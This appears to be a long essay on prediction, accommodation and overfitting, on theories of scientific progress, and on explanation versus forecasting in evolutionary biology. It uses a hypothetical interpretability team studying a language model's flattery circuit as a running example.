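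Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use this idea to explain when prediction matters. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. If other people can calculate each theory's score, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data. But if they don't know what the theories say or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she has not overfitted, and they have no such evidence about Annie. On this view, accommodation is a fault only when the method used doesn't guard against overfitting. For example, someone who measures a desk and concludes that it is about 150 cm wide has accommodated the measurement and done nothing wrong.

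Akaike's formula is not a general substitute for prediction. *State of the field* points out that it holds only under certain assumptions, which it can't be used to check. It also depends on how one counts parameters. If someone fixes nine of the polynomial's ten coefficients beforehand, only one is left to adjust, and there is no formal rule for when that is legitimate. For an explanation in words, such as the flattery team's, there is no agreed way to count parameters.

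*What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still does well on new data. Researchers can tell whether a given case is benign only by testing the model on new data. A model that passes this test may still be a poor explanation. Del Giudice (2024) warns that researchers who tune models for prediction often make them unrealistic on purpose to prevent overfitting, and that it is a fallacy to read such models as descriptions of how things work.

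### Old facts as tests

Penny could not have fitted her theory to the second part of the data, because she didn't use it. Likewise, a theorist who builds a theory without using a well-known fact could not have fitted the theory to that fact. Philosophers call such a fact use-novel.

The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, moves slowly around the sun. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that it moves about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's laws imply. Some suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on Mercury, and they could choose the planet's mass and orbit to give the right figure. In 1915 Einstein derived the figure from general relativity without adjusting anything to fit it. Other observations had already fixed the mass of the sun and the size of Mercury's orbit, so his answer could easily have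 been wrong. Its agreement with observation strongly supports the theory, even though astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than fifty years.

One objection is that use-novelty makes the strength of evidence depend on what a theorist was thinking, which is hard to establish afterwards. Scholars have disagreed about the Mercury case, for example. The philosopher John Worrall, who helped to develop the idea, came to ask whether the theorist *needed* the fact to arrive at the theory. By this standard, even if Einstein often thought about Mercury's orbit, it still counts as a test of general relativity if he could have reached the theory without it.

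Worrall's account also explains why a fact supports a theory less when a theorist uses it to set an adjustable parameter. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that appear when the light passes through two slits. Those bands support a particular wavelength only for someone who already accepts that light is a wave, and they do not support the wave theory itself. Once the wavelength is fixed, however, the theory implies a definite pattern for light passing through a single slit. That pattern supports the theory, even if somebody recorded it years earlier. *State of the field* objects that few theories have such a clear mathematical structure. When nobody can tell which facts a theory needed, a prediction made before the facts were known is better evidence that the theorist did not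 use them.

Old evidence can therefore do some of what a successful prediction does. Testing a theory against a fact that played no part in building it guards against fudging. Such a fact can also help decide between rival theories that give different results for it, as Newton's and Einstein's laws do for Mercury's orbit. Old records can also test a theory under new conditions, if they cover conditions unlike those the theorist worked from. But records cover only what has already happened, and to act on them someone must infer what will happen next. Unread conversations from last year could test the flattery team's account well, but none of them comes from the medical service that opens next week.

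### Why the sense of understanding is no substitute

The philosopher Charles Peirce compared accepting a good explanation to turning a key in a lock. If people could reliably feel when an explanation was right, they could do without tests. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, replies that alchemists surely had this feeling too, and traces much of it to two well-documented biases.

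Hindsight can distort people's memory of what they expected. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trip, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not. After three to six months, 84% of them showed this bias. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) also describes it in legal decisions, medical diagnoses and elections.

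Anyone who explains a known event is in the same position as the people in Nixon's case. Trout suggests demonstrating this by telling a colleague that any given bystander is more likely to help a person in trouble when more bystanders are present. The colleague will probably find an obvious reason for this. The demonstrator then reveals that the experiment found the opposite.

The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States, and what odds they would give that their answers were right. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right only 73% of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, people were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Physicists, economists and demographers have shown the same bias even within their own fields.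 Trout thinks the feeling of understanding does particular harm because it leads people to think they can stop looking. He grants that it sometimes accompanies correct explanations, such as Darwin's, but it accompanies false ones too often for people to use it to tell which are correct.

In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured how much people overrate their understanding of how things work, an error they called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the basic design, Yale students learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding and then rated how well they understood a long list of devices and other things. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how a few of the devices worked, such as a zip, a lock or a flush toilet. They then answered a probing question, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and read an expert's short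 explanation. After each of these three steps, they rated their original understanding again. The ratings fell once the students had tried to write an explanation, and they stayed below their starting level.

Later experiments showed that the effect varied with the kind of knowledge, so it was not just general overconfidence. Ratings also fell for natural phenomena such as the tides, but much less for facts such as the names of capital cities, and hardly at all for procedures such as baking or for the plots of films. Among devices, the illusion was strongest for those with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work together. This is a hazard in interpretability, where researchers can inspect every number in a network.

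*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may share the illusion. The experiments did not test scientists on their own subjects, so they do not establish this, but the findings on expert overconfidence make it plausible. Writing an explanation out in full is an easy precaution that would expose steps the flattery team had skipped, but it would not show that a detailed, fluent account was false.

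Feedback works better against overconfidence. Trout mentions a study in which Arkes and colleagues eliminated overconfidence by repeatedly giving people specially prepared feedback on their judgements, but doubts that scientists ever get similar feedback on their explanations. A series of predictions comes closer to this than most scientific work does, because the people who make the predictions learn from each result whether they were right.

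## What scientific progress consists in

Successful predictions can help scientists tell whether they have made progress, but they don't establish what progress is. The history of the atom shows why progress is hard to define. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J. J. Thomson put electrons inside them, Ernest Rutherford added a nucleus, Niels Bohr gave the electrons fixed orbits, and Erwin Schrödinger replaced the orbits with regions where an electron is likely to be found. As Dellsén notes in *The Noetic Approach*, each model improved on the one before, though at best only the last is close to fully accurate. Philosophers agree that these changes were progress but disagree about what increased from one model to the next.

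Their disagreement is about how well science represents the world, so larger budgets and fairer hiring, though welcome, don't count as progress in this sense. The answer matters in practice because scientists have less reason to take on a project that would add nothing to progress even if it succeeded.

### Four accounts

Karl Popper and, in more detail, Ilkka Niiniluoto held that science progresses when its accepted theories get closer to the truth. A new theory is closer if it makes true claims where the old one made none, or if it corrects some of the old one's errors. Niiniluoto defines the closeness, or truthlikeness, of a theory H like this:

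```
truthlikeness of H = 1 - distance between H and C*

C* = the most informative true statement in a given language
```

A theory can score higher in one language than in another, and philosophers dispute how much this matters.

For Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, science progresses by solving problems. According to Laudan, a field progresses when its unsolved problems become fewer or less important. What counts as a problem or a solution depends on the field's research tradition, its shared assumptions about what it studies and how to study it. Neither the premise of a problem nor its solution has to be true. Bloodletting cures hardly any diseases, but medieval physicians believed it cured most of them and had theories to explain why. On Laudan's account, those theories were progress at the time.

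Alexander Bird argued in 2007 that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge. Knowledge requires a true belief, justified in a way that keeps it from being true by accident. In *The Noetic Account of Scientific Progress and the Factivity of Understanding*, Sterpetti recounts Bird's main argument against the truthlikeness account. Imagine a community that forms its beliefs by astrology and, by luck, is always right. One member then shows that astrology is unreliable, and the others abandon their beliefs. If progress were the accumulation of truths, the community would have progressed while it trusted astrology and regressed when it stopped, which Bird thinks is the wrong way round.

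On the fourth account, which Dellsén proposed in *Scientific Progress* (2016), science progresses precisely when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than before. He calls this the noetic account, from a Greek word for understanding.

### What the "or" allows

Under this definition, either explaining or predicting is enough for progress. Dellsén says that someone who can correctly predict changes in the weather from a range of barometer readings partly understands the weather, even if they can't explain it. One lucky forecast would not be enough. A correct explanation is also progress even if nobody can use it to forecast anything, so a science that explains the past and forecasts little can make progress in the full sense.

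Scientists can meet Dellsén's definition without being able to predict what will happen, but they must still *grasp* the explanation. Dellsén follows the philosopher Stephen Grimm in taking this to involve an ability to anticipate how a thing would behave if parts of it were different. For example, anyone who grasps how a model's components produce flattery can say roughly what would change if one of them were missing.

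### The argument from cases

Dellsén's argument against Bird has three premises:

1. If progress is the growth of knowledge, it occurs whenever knowledge grows and at no other time.
2. In some episodes understanding grows without any growth in knowledge, and these are progress.
3. In other episodes knowledge grows without any growth in understanding, and these are not progress.

It follows that progress isn't the growth of knowledge. Dellsén concludes that it goes with understanding instead.

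His main example of understanding without knowledge is a paper Einstein published in 1905. Einstein showed that if heat is the motion of molecules, small particles suspended in a liquid should move visibly under a microscope. He said this might be the jittery movement known as Brownian motion, but that he had too little information to judge. Many physicists still doubted that molecules existed. So Einstein didn't know whether his explanation was true or whether it applied to a real phenomenon, yet the paper was a major advance.

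A defender of Bird might reply that Einstein did gain some knowledge, namely that molecules would explain the motion if both were real. Dellsén answers with an example that Bird had used against Laudan. The fourteenth-century scholar Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. If Oresme had devised a false theory that would explain this, he would have had the same kind of hypothetical knowledge as Einstein. Nobody should call that progress, because his explanation, unlike Einstein's, would have been incorrect.

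Dellsén (2021), in *Understanding scientific progress*, adds the case of heredity. Between 1902 and 1904, Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri proposed that chromosomes carry inherited traits. In the previous decades, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann had each proposed a carrier that does not exist. Dellsén argues that these failures gave biologists reason to distrust the next theory, however good the direct evidence, so they could not yet know it was true. It would be odd if earlier failures stopped the correct theory from being progress. But three failures may not outweigh the evidence from Boveri's experiments on sea urchins and Sutton's work on grasshoppers. If they don't, biologists did know the theory was true, and the case is not an example of progress without knowledge.

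The cases of knowledge without understanding are deliberately trivial. Someone records which outcome a random device produced on one occasion. Someone else finds that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the local stork population. A group of untrained observers records the time and date of every seagull sighting around New York, but not where they were or how many of them were looking. They all learn truths, but none that help anyone explain or predict anything. Sterpetti cites a mathematical result by Calude and Longo that such truths are easy to find. Any large enough database, whatever its subject, must contain spurious correlations, and the larger it is, the more of its correlations are spurious.

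### Truth and useful falsehoods

Dellsén requires the essential parts of an explanation to be true. Without this requirement, Oresme's theory would count as progress. Yet many good explanations contain deliberate falsehoods. The standard derivation of Boyle's law, which says that the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume, assumes that gas molecules never collide, although they collide constantly. Dellsén, following Strevens, argues that the assumption helps because it makes clear that the law does not depend on collisions. A falsehood is therefore acceptable if it concerns something that makes no difference to what is being explained. A circuit diagram can likewise leave out hundreds of weakly involved components if they make no difference to what it explains, but researchers have to check that they don't.

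Sterpetti doubts that this middle position is stable. Scientists have often explained and predicted things with theories that were partly false, so success at either does not guarantee truth. Dellsén wants a realist account, on which understanding ultimately depends on getting the world right, so he needs to explain which truths it depends on. Sterpetti considers basing it on truths about what is possible, but finds that one version of this would commit Dellsén to the reality of other possible worlds, which is a lot for a theory of progress to assume. The objection seems weaker for Boyle's law, which is false but conveys a truth that is easy to identify, than for theories whose central claims were wrong.

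### The revised account

In the 2021 paper, Dellsén defines understanding by what lies behind the abilities to explain and predict. To understand something is to grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what it does not. He calls this a dependency model. Christiaan Huygens's law for a pendulum is a compact example:

```
T ≈ 2π √(L / g)

T = time for one full swing, L = length, g = gravitational acceleration
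```

A one-metre pendulum takes about two seconds to swing back and forth, and a four-metre pendulum takes about four. The law also implies that the weight of the bob doesn't affect this time and that the width of the swing affects it very little.

This version changes the account in three ways. First, the definition no longer joins explaining and predicting with an "or", but treats them as two uses of the same model. Even someone who predicts storms from a barometer relies on a true claim about dependence, namely that the readings and the storms are connected somehow, perhaps through a common cause. Second, learning what something does *not* depend on now counts as understanding. Third, progress now occurs when research makes information publicly available that enables relevant members of society to understand more, rather than when scientists themselves understand more. Results that a company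 keeps secret don't qualify, because Dellsén thinks a definition of progress should not encourage secrecy.

The revision also helps with an objection to the 2016 version. Park (2017), in *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?*, points out that the "or" would make the bad-air theory of disease an advance on the older theory of the four humours if the bad-air theory predicted more. On the revised account, supporters of the bad-air theory would deserve credit for any real connection they found between foul places and illness, but not for their mistake about the cause.

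### In defence of knowledge

Dellsén distinguishes changes that constitute progress from changes that only promote it. A change constitutes progress if it is an improvement whatever happens next. It promotes progress if it is an improvement only because it makes later progress more likely. The botanist Robert Brown promoted progress when he observed Brownian motion in 1827, and Einstein's explanation of the motion constituted progress. A decisive experiment that only promotes progress may still contribute more than many small explanations that constitute it.

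Park defends Bird by dropping this distinction. He counts gaining a means to knowledge as progress in itself, as long as the change is in scientists' ideas or findings rather than, say, their funding. On this view, Einstein's paper was progress because it helped Jean Perrin establish the existence of molecules in 1908. Likewise, Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, proposed in 1912 on too little evidence to count as knowledge, was progress because it prepared the way for plate tectonics in the 1960s. Park is right to count both as progress, but his reason is doubtful. If nobody had followed up Einstein's paper, it would not have been progress on Park's view, even though it would have contained the same correct explanation.

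Park's reply about trivial knowledge is better. He imagines a project that explains why each of a million people has the number of hairs they do. Alice, for example, has 1,020 because she had 1,030 and lost ten in the shower. The project would produce a million correct explanations, but no journal would publish them. If Dellsén can dismiss these as insignificant understanding, then Bird can dismiss the stork example as insignificant knowledge. Both sides need a theory of what makes a finding significant, and neither supplies one. The case against Bird therefore rests mainly on Einstein and similar examples.

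Emmerson (2022), in *Understanding and scientific progress*, argues that Dellsén describes those examples too loosely, so that each can be read as a case where the scientist gains both knowledge and understanding or as one where he gains neither. If so, Einstein either had good enough reason to accept the molecular theory, and so came to know why the particles move, or had only a possible explanation. Dellsén can partly answer this, because he allows readers to treat his definition of understanding as a stipulation. The question is then whether science is better off with a correct explanation that nobody can yet justify. It seems to be, but Dellsén can't show this by appealing to what people ordinarily mean by "understand".

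In a later paper, *Scientific Understanding, Fictional Understanding, and Scientific Progress*, Park (2019) objects that understanding without belief or justification belongs in fiction. In Park's example, one child explains to another that Batman could beat Superman by carrying Kryptonite, and the other understands. Park overlooks Dellsén's requirement of accuracy, which the molecular theory meets and the Kryptonite theory doesn't. Park also discusses Ignaz Semmelweis, who rejected five false explanations of the high death rate in a Vienna maternity ward before he traced it to material from autopsies. Park argues that these five rejections were not progress on the 2016 definition. They were progress on the revised definition, because each showed something that the deaths did not depend on.

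### How scientists describe their aims

Since philosophers' intuitions about such cases differ, Mizrahi looked at how scientists write. *Conceptions of Scientific Progress in Scientific Practice* reports a search of articles and book chapters in JSTOR, a digital library, for the words "truth", "knowledge" and "understanding" in passages about the aims or goals of research. Scientists used "knowledge" and "understanding" significantly more often than "truth", but neither of the two significantly more often than the other. A follow-up using the same methods, *What is the Basic Unit of Scientific Progress?*, found little support for the problem-solving account over the other three.

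This is weak evidence about what progress is. As Mizrahi acknowledges, scientists may not use these words as philosophers do. They may, for instance, say "knowledge" when they mean true belief. Niiniluoto has also argued that a definition of progress should provide a standard for judging what scientists do, which a count of their words can't do. Still, the result suggests that scientists don't see understanding as a minor by-product of their work.

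### One circuit, four verdicts

Suppose the flattery team publishes its account of the circuit, and the account is true. The team can say what each component contributes, but it still can't predict how often the model will flatter users of the medical service.

| Progress is | Has the team made progress? |
|---|---|
| Getting closer to the truth | Yes, if the account adds true claims to those researchers already accepted |
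| Solving more problems | Yes, if the field regards the workings of flattery as a problem and the account as a solution |
| Gaining knowledge | Only if the team has enough evidence to know that the account is true |
| Gaining understanding | Yes, on both of Dellsén's versions |

None of the four accounts requires a behavioural forecast for progress in general, but each verdict has a complication. Dellsén objects that, on the truthlikeness account, a claim that follows logically from accepted theories adds nothing to their content. Newton's explanation of Kepler's laws would not bring science closer to the truth if scientists already accepted its premises. The problem is more acute here because researchers already have every weight in the network and know its mathematics exactly. If the team's explanation follows from these and the text of the conversations, it adds no new content, even though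 nobody understood the flattery before. That counts against the truthlikeness account, because working out what the numbers mean is a large part of interpretability.

On the problem-solving account, whether understanding without prediction counts as progress depends on the field's standards for a solution, and interpretability researchers disagree about how to judge their work. Those who accept only forecasts as solutions would say that understanding without prediction leaves the problem unsolved. A false explanation would also count as progress if it met the field's standards.

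Whether the team has gained knowledge depends on its evidence. If the account merely fits the conversations the team used to build it, Bird would probably say the team has made no progress yet. Park could say it has, provided the account later helps someone establish the truth.

On Dellsén's revised account, progress comes in degrees, so the missing forecast may still matter, depending on why the team can't make one. If the reason is that the team doesn't know how often patients will state mistaken opinions, its model of the circuit may be complete. If the reason is that other components might override the circuit in medical conversations, the team is missing part of what flattery depends on and has made less progress.

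The distinction between constituting and promoting progress applies here too. The team's recordings don't explain anything by themselves, but they promote progress if they help researchers find the circuit. A false account could also promote progress by prompting an experiment that reveals the real mechanism. A laboratory deciding what to fund could reasonably care more about whether the work will promote progress than about whether the first account is right.

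### Being right and being able to tell

All these verdicts assumed that the account was true. Dellsén says that progress depends on accuracy, and gives confirmation a supporting role. Scientists test their claims to find out which are true, but a correct theory is progress even before anyone has enough evidence to know that it is correct. He concedes that without confirmation nobody could tell an accurate model from inaccurate ones, so people would rarely use it to increase their understanding.

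Park compares this with theories of truth. Someone can hold that a statement is true if it corresponds to the facts, yet have no way to check whether a particular statement does. Likewise, being hard to apply does not make a definition of progress wrong. But Park also points out that if understanding needs no justification, Einstein could have understood Brownian motion in 1905 without being entitled to conclude that water is made of molecules. In the same way, the flattery team could understand its model without being entitled to tell the developer anything about it.

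McCoy (2022), in *Understanding the Progress of Science*, suggests treating success at solving problems as a measure of how much scientists understand. This helps only if a false account would fail to solve those problems. Suppose a second team publishes a different account of the same flattery. Both accounts fit every recorded conversation and correctly imply that disabling the components reduces flattery. But they contradict each other about what those components do, so at most one is right. On Dellsén's view, one team may have made progress where the other has not, and neither the teams nor the developer can yet tell which.

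## Evolutionary biology: explaining the past, forecasting little

Evolutionary biology is philosophers' usual example of a science that explains without predicting. Michael Scriven, who raised the case of paresis against Hempel, argued in his 1959 essay *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* that biologists can explain why a species flourished or died out even though nobody could have predicted it. Douglas quotes his conclusion that the task of evolutionary biology is to explain, not to predict. Mayr (1961), a leading evolutionary biologist, agreed. Nobody looking at the reptiles of the Permian period, more than 250 million years ago, would have guessed that most of the flourishing groups would die out and that an undistinguished one would give rise to the mammals.

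### Scriven's reasons

Under natural selection, a heritable trait spreads if the animals that have it leave more offspring than those that don't. Whether a trait helps depends on where the animals live and what happens there. Suppose a few rodents on a low island swim well. Swimming makes little difference until a storm floods the island and drowns the others. A biologist who arrives a century later can explain why all the island's rodents are good swimmers. To predict this before the storm, a biologist would have had to foresee the flood and guess that swimming would matter more than teeth, fur or hearing.

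Part of Scriven's argument, as Leconte summarises it in *The predictive capacity of biological theories*, is that fitness connects an organism to its environment, so nobody can predict changes in fitness without predicting changes in the environment. A trait's value may also become apparent only after the event that made it valuable, as with the rodents. Chance also limits prediction. Scriven points out in *Explanation in the Biological Sciences* (1969) that radiation sometimes causes a mutation that an organism can survive. Biologists may later be certain that radiation was the cause, but on any given occasion they should bet against such a mutation.

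These difficulties matter more under some conditions than others, as an experiment Mayr describes shows. Thomas Park put two species of flour beetle together in sifted flour, where one species always displaced the other. At 34°C and 70% humidity, *Tribolium castaneum* won all 30 trials. At 24°C and 30% humidity, *Tribolium confusum* won all 20. At 29°C and 70% humidity, *castaneum* won 55 trials and *confusum* 11. An ecologist could therefore be almost sure of the winner in the hottest flour but could give only odds at 29°C.

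Mayr also complained that the reliable predictions of natural selection are trivial, such as the prediction that fitter individuals will on average leave more offspring. That is true by definition if "fitter" means "likely to leave more offspring". Leconte reports a reply by the philosopher Mary Williams, who compared evolutionary theory to statistical physics. Physicists can predict how a gas will behave without predicting the path of any molecule, and biologists can likewise make predictions about populations without saying which individuals will have a given feature. The comparison works well for a large population over a few generations, but less well for the history of life, which has happened only once. Mayr noted that a sample of five or 20 gas molecules would not follow the gas laws neatly either.

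### Thirty years of Darwin's finches

Scriven's claim is hard to judge from the distant past, because nobody was there to try a forecast. Long field studies allow a better test. *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2002) covers two species, the medium ground finch and the cactus finch, on the small Galápagos island of Daphne Major from the early 1970s to 2001. The Grants marked and measured the birds and recorded which survived each year and, in most years, which bred. The medium ground finch eats mostly small seeds, while the cactus finch depends on cactus seeds and flowers in the dry season.

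Over a single generation, evolution was predictable. Biologists calculate the expected change with a simple equation:

```
R = h² × S

R  = change in the average from one generation to the next
S  = average among the survivors - average before selection
h² = heritability, the share of the variation that
     parents pass on to their offspring
```

If the survivors of a drought have beaks 0.4 standard deviations larger than the average before it, and the heritability is 0.7, the next generation's beaks should be 0.28 standard deviations larger than the old average. Heritabilities on Daphne Major were high, between 0.5 and 0.9. In ten cases of strong selection, the calculated changes correlated well with those the Grants observed (r = 0.83, where 1 is perfect). But the equation requires S, the difference between the survivors' average and the old average, which the Grants could measure only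 once they knew which birds had survived. It predicts the beak size of the survivors' offspring, but not when the next drought will come.

The Grants could not have predicted how the finches would evolve over thirty years. Body size in the medium ground finch fell, rose sharply and then fell again more slowly. Its beak abruptly became more pointed in the mid-1980s and stayed that way. Cactus finches gradually became smaller, and their beaks became blunter. If the Grants had stopped after ten years, they would have found only one difference from the starting point, in the beak size of the medium ground finch.

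Biologists can explain particularly well why the cactus finches' beaks became blunter. In 1983 an El Niño event brought an extraordinarily long wet season. Vines grew over the cactus bushes, the cactus finches lost much of their food, and many females died because the males dominated them. When breeding resumed in 1987 after two years of drought, male cactus finches outnumbered females. All 23 female cactus finches found mates of their own species, but two of the 115 female ground finches paired with male cactus finches. The young of these mixed pairs later bred with cactus finches, because finches choose mates largely by the song they learned from their fathers. This brought genes for blunter beaks into the cactus finch population.

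Nobody in 1973 could have predicted that chain of events, yet the explanation is testable. If interbreeding was the cause, beak shape should have become more variable among cactus finches, and the increase should disappear when the known hybrids and their young are left out of the data. The explanation meets Douglas's requirement because the variance more than doubled, from 0.43 to 1.03, and leaving those birds out effectively removed the increase.

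### Measuring predictability in stick insects

The Grants showed that long-run forecasts would have failed, but not how badly. Nosil, Villoutreix and colleagues, in *Natural selection and the predictability of evolution in Timema stick insects* (2018), measured this for a wingless insect that lives on shrubs in the mountains around Santa Barbara, California. Some are green with a white stripe, which hides them on one kind of shrub, and others are plain green, which hides them on another. A minority are dark and hard to see on stems. The researchers recorded the appearance of 34,383 insects over 25 years.

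At one site, the researchers had an unbroken 18-year record. They hid the later part, forecast it from the earlier part, and scored the forecasts on a scale (r²) from 0, where they accounted for none of the variation, to 1, where they accounted for all of it. The score was 0.14 for the proportion of dark insects but 0.86 for the proportion of striped ones. Forecasts of the striped proportion three to five years ahead were nearly perfect.

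The type of selection seems to explain the difference. Birds probably learn to look for whichever pattern is common, so a rare pattern gives better protection until it becomes common, and striped insects increase one year and decrease the next. To test this, the team released 1,000 insects on shrubs where stripes are good camouflage. When striped insects made up a fifth of those released, their share rose in all ten groups, but when they made up four fifths, it rose in some groups and fell in others. Stripes therefore lost their advantage when they were common but did not clearly become a disadvantage.

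Dark insects became more common in years with warm springs, perhaps because the plants were dry and brown, but in the laboratory they tolerated heat less well than green ones. They also have fewer fungal infections and mate more successfully. Researchers would have to weigh these conflicting influences and predict the weather to forecast how common dark insects will be.

The accurate forecasts of stripes did not depend on knowing any of this, because the forecasting method only projects a series of numbers from its own past. The explanation in terms of birds is useful because it suggests when the forecasts should fail, for instance if the birds disappeared. An interpretability team that could forecast a model's flattery from past conversations would likewise need an explanation to suggest when its forecasts should fail.

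### Unknown conditions or a wrong theory?

A ten-year forecast of finches' beaks combines a theory of selection with assumptions about the weather. If the forecast fails, the theory may be wrong, or the forecasters may not have known how much rain would fall. Scientists can often tell which by redoing the calculation afterwards with the conditions that actually occurred. If the result then fits, the theory was sound and the forecasters lacked information. The Grants' equation passed this kind of check over one generation.

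Over longer periods the evidence is less clear. When Nosil and colleagues applied their forecasting method to records of Darwin's finches and two kinds of moth, typical scores were between 0.03 and 0.18. Adding rainfall raised the score for the medium ground finch by an average of only 0.08 and did not help with the cactus finch. The researchers suggest that the model lacked data on seed size, and that perhaps only extreme droughts have strong effects. They conclude that poor forecasts can result from limited data and understanding rather than from inherent randomness. That is plausible, and the contrast between stripes and colour supports it. But until someone adds data on seed size and the forecasts improve, we won't know how much of the failure is due to missing information and how much to chance.

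Either way, poor forecasts are weak evidence against the theory of natural selection, because the theory does not imply that anyone can forecast well without knowing the conditions. But if its supporters could blame every failure on unknown conditions, the theory would be untestable, so they need to find predictions that do not depend on those conditions.

### Fossils that nobody has found yet

Some of the best predictions in evolutionary biology are about the past. In the late 1990s the palaeontologists Neil Shubin and Edward Daeschler were looking for an animal intermediate between fish and four-limbed land animals. The closest known fish were about 380 million years old, and the earliest good skeletons with four limbs were about 365 million years old. If land animals had descended from such fish, intermediate forms should have lived between those dates, probably in shallow fresh water.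 So they looked for exposed stream deposits of that age. They found some on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, and in 2004, after several expeditions, their team discovered *Tiktaalik* there. It had scales and fins like a fish, but also a neck, and its fins contained bones corresponding to an upper arm, a forearm and parts of a wrist.

The prediction was risky, since the team could easily have found only ordinary fish. But finding *Tiktaalik* didn't confirm everything the team had assumed. In 2010 Grzegorz Niedźwiedzki and colleagues reported footprints of four-limbed animals in Polish rocks about 390 million years old. Some palaeontologists doubt that these are footprints. If they are, four-limbed animals existed before *Tiktaalik*, which would then be a late survivor of the intermediate stage. The discovery of *Tiktaalik* is therefore good evidence that such intermediates existed,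 but not of when the first limbs evolved.

Evolutionary theory also implies that certain fossils should not occur together. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane is usually credited with the remark that fossil rabbits in the Precambrian would refute evolution. Precambrian rocks are more than 538 million years old, and rabbits could not have existed before the fish, first land vertebrates and early mammals they descend from. A single misplaced rabbit would rightly make geologists suspect a hoax or disturbed rock. Many well-dated ones would seriously undermine the accepted history of life, but collectors have found none in two centuries of searching for fossils.

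Mayr wondered whether correct guesses about the results of past events are genuine predictions. In Douglas's sense they are, since nobody had seen *Tiktaalik* when the team chose where to dig. But these predictions mainly test common descent, the claim that living things share ancestors. A biologist who believed in common descent but rejected natural selection would have expected the same fossils in the same order, so natural selection needs other tests.

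### What kind of change, and how fast

Biologists can test natural selection by predicting a class of outcome, for example that populations in similar circumstances will change in similar ways. In *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild*, Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues (2024) extended the stick-insect study to ten separate populations, with 48,349 insects and 30 years of data. In all ten, the share of striped insects tended to fall after it had been high and rise after it had been low. Random errors in the yearly counts can produce a similar pattern, so the experiments with released insects remain important. In *Shared Selection and Genetic Architecture Drive Strikingly Repeatable Evolution*, Owens, Caseys and colleagues likewise found that four hybrid sunflower populations, planted at natural sites and followed for up to 14 years, evolved in much the same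 way.

Some predictions concern where in the genome change will occur. Leconte discusses work by the biologists Virginie Orgogozo and David Stern, who collected published cases in which researchers had identified the mutation behind a visible difference. They argued that evolutionary changes should often occur in the DNA that switches certain genes on and off, because some of these genes respond to many signals and control a whole structure by themselves. One such gene, *scute*, controls the growth of bristles on a fruit fly's back. Biologists already knew its role in evolution, so this case tested the argument against an old fact, but Orgogozo and Stern also predicted that similar genes would be hotspots of evolutionary change for other traits.

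Such predictions become less reliable over long periods, because they mostly concern variation that already exists. Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues found that new forms of camouflage had arisen through several large rearrangements of DNA. The later course of evolution therefore depended partly on which mutations happened to occur, as Scriven's point about chance would suggest.

Influenza forecasters try to predict near-term rates of change. They have to, because health agencies must choose the strains for a vaccine more than six months before the flu season, and the virus changes in the meantime. In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that predicts how common each strain of the H3N2 type will be a year later:

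```
share next year = share this year × e^f

f = the strain's fitness relative to the other strains
```

A strain with f = 0.7 would roughly double its share. Łuksza and Lässig estimated f from the virus's genetic sequence. Mutations where human antibodies attach raise a strain's fitness because fewer people are immune to it, while most mutations elsewhere in the same protein lower its fitness. The forecast is therefore based on an explanation of why strains spread, and it predicted the growth and decline of most major groups of strains in past seasons.

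Later results have been mixed. In 2020 John Huddleston and colleagues found that forecasts improved when they included laboratory measurements of how well existing antibodies recognise each strain. A year later Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues showed that single mutations are much harder to forecast. The best predictor of whether a mutation would take over the whole population was how common it already was, as one would expect if chance alone were at work. In 2025 Wenxian Shi and colleagues at MIT described VaxSeer, a machine-learning system for choosing vaccine strains. In a test on ten past seasons, its choices for H3N2 would have matched the circulating viruses better than the World Health Organization's in nine seasons, and its choices for H1N1 would have done at least as well in six.

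All these forecasts start from strains already circulating, so they can't predict a strain that enters the human population from another species. In 2009, while many experts were watching bird flu in Asia, a pandemic began with a virus from pigs in Mexico.

### Stories that are too easy to tell

If evolutionary biologists seldom have to predict a particular outcome, they may accept an explanation merely because it sounds right. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this charge in their 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They accused many colleagues of dividing an animal into separate traits, inventing a use for each, and inventing another when the first proved wrong. But a trait might have spread by chance or be a by-product of something else. Spandrels, the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome, are by-products. Artists decorate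 them, but they exist only because round arches leave gaps.

One study that Gould and Lewontin criticized was David Barash's work on mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males were aggressive the first time and much less so later. Barash argued that a male has reason to drive off rivals only while they could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the stuffed bird was harmless, and that Barash could have checked this by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. A similar study of eastern bluebirds by other researchers did not find the behaviour that Barash's explanation required.

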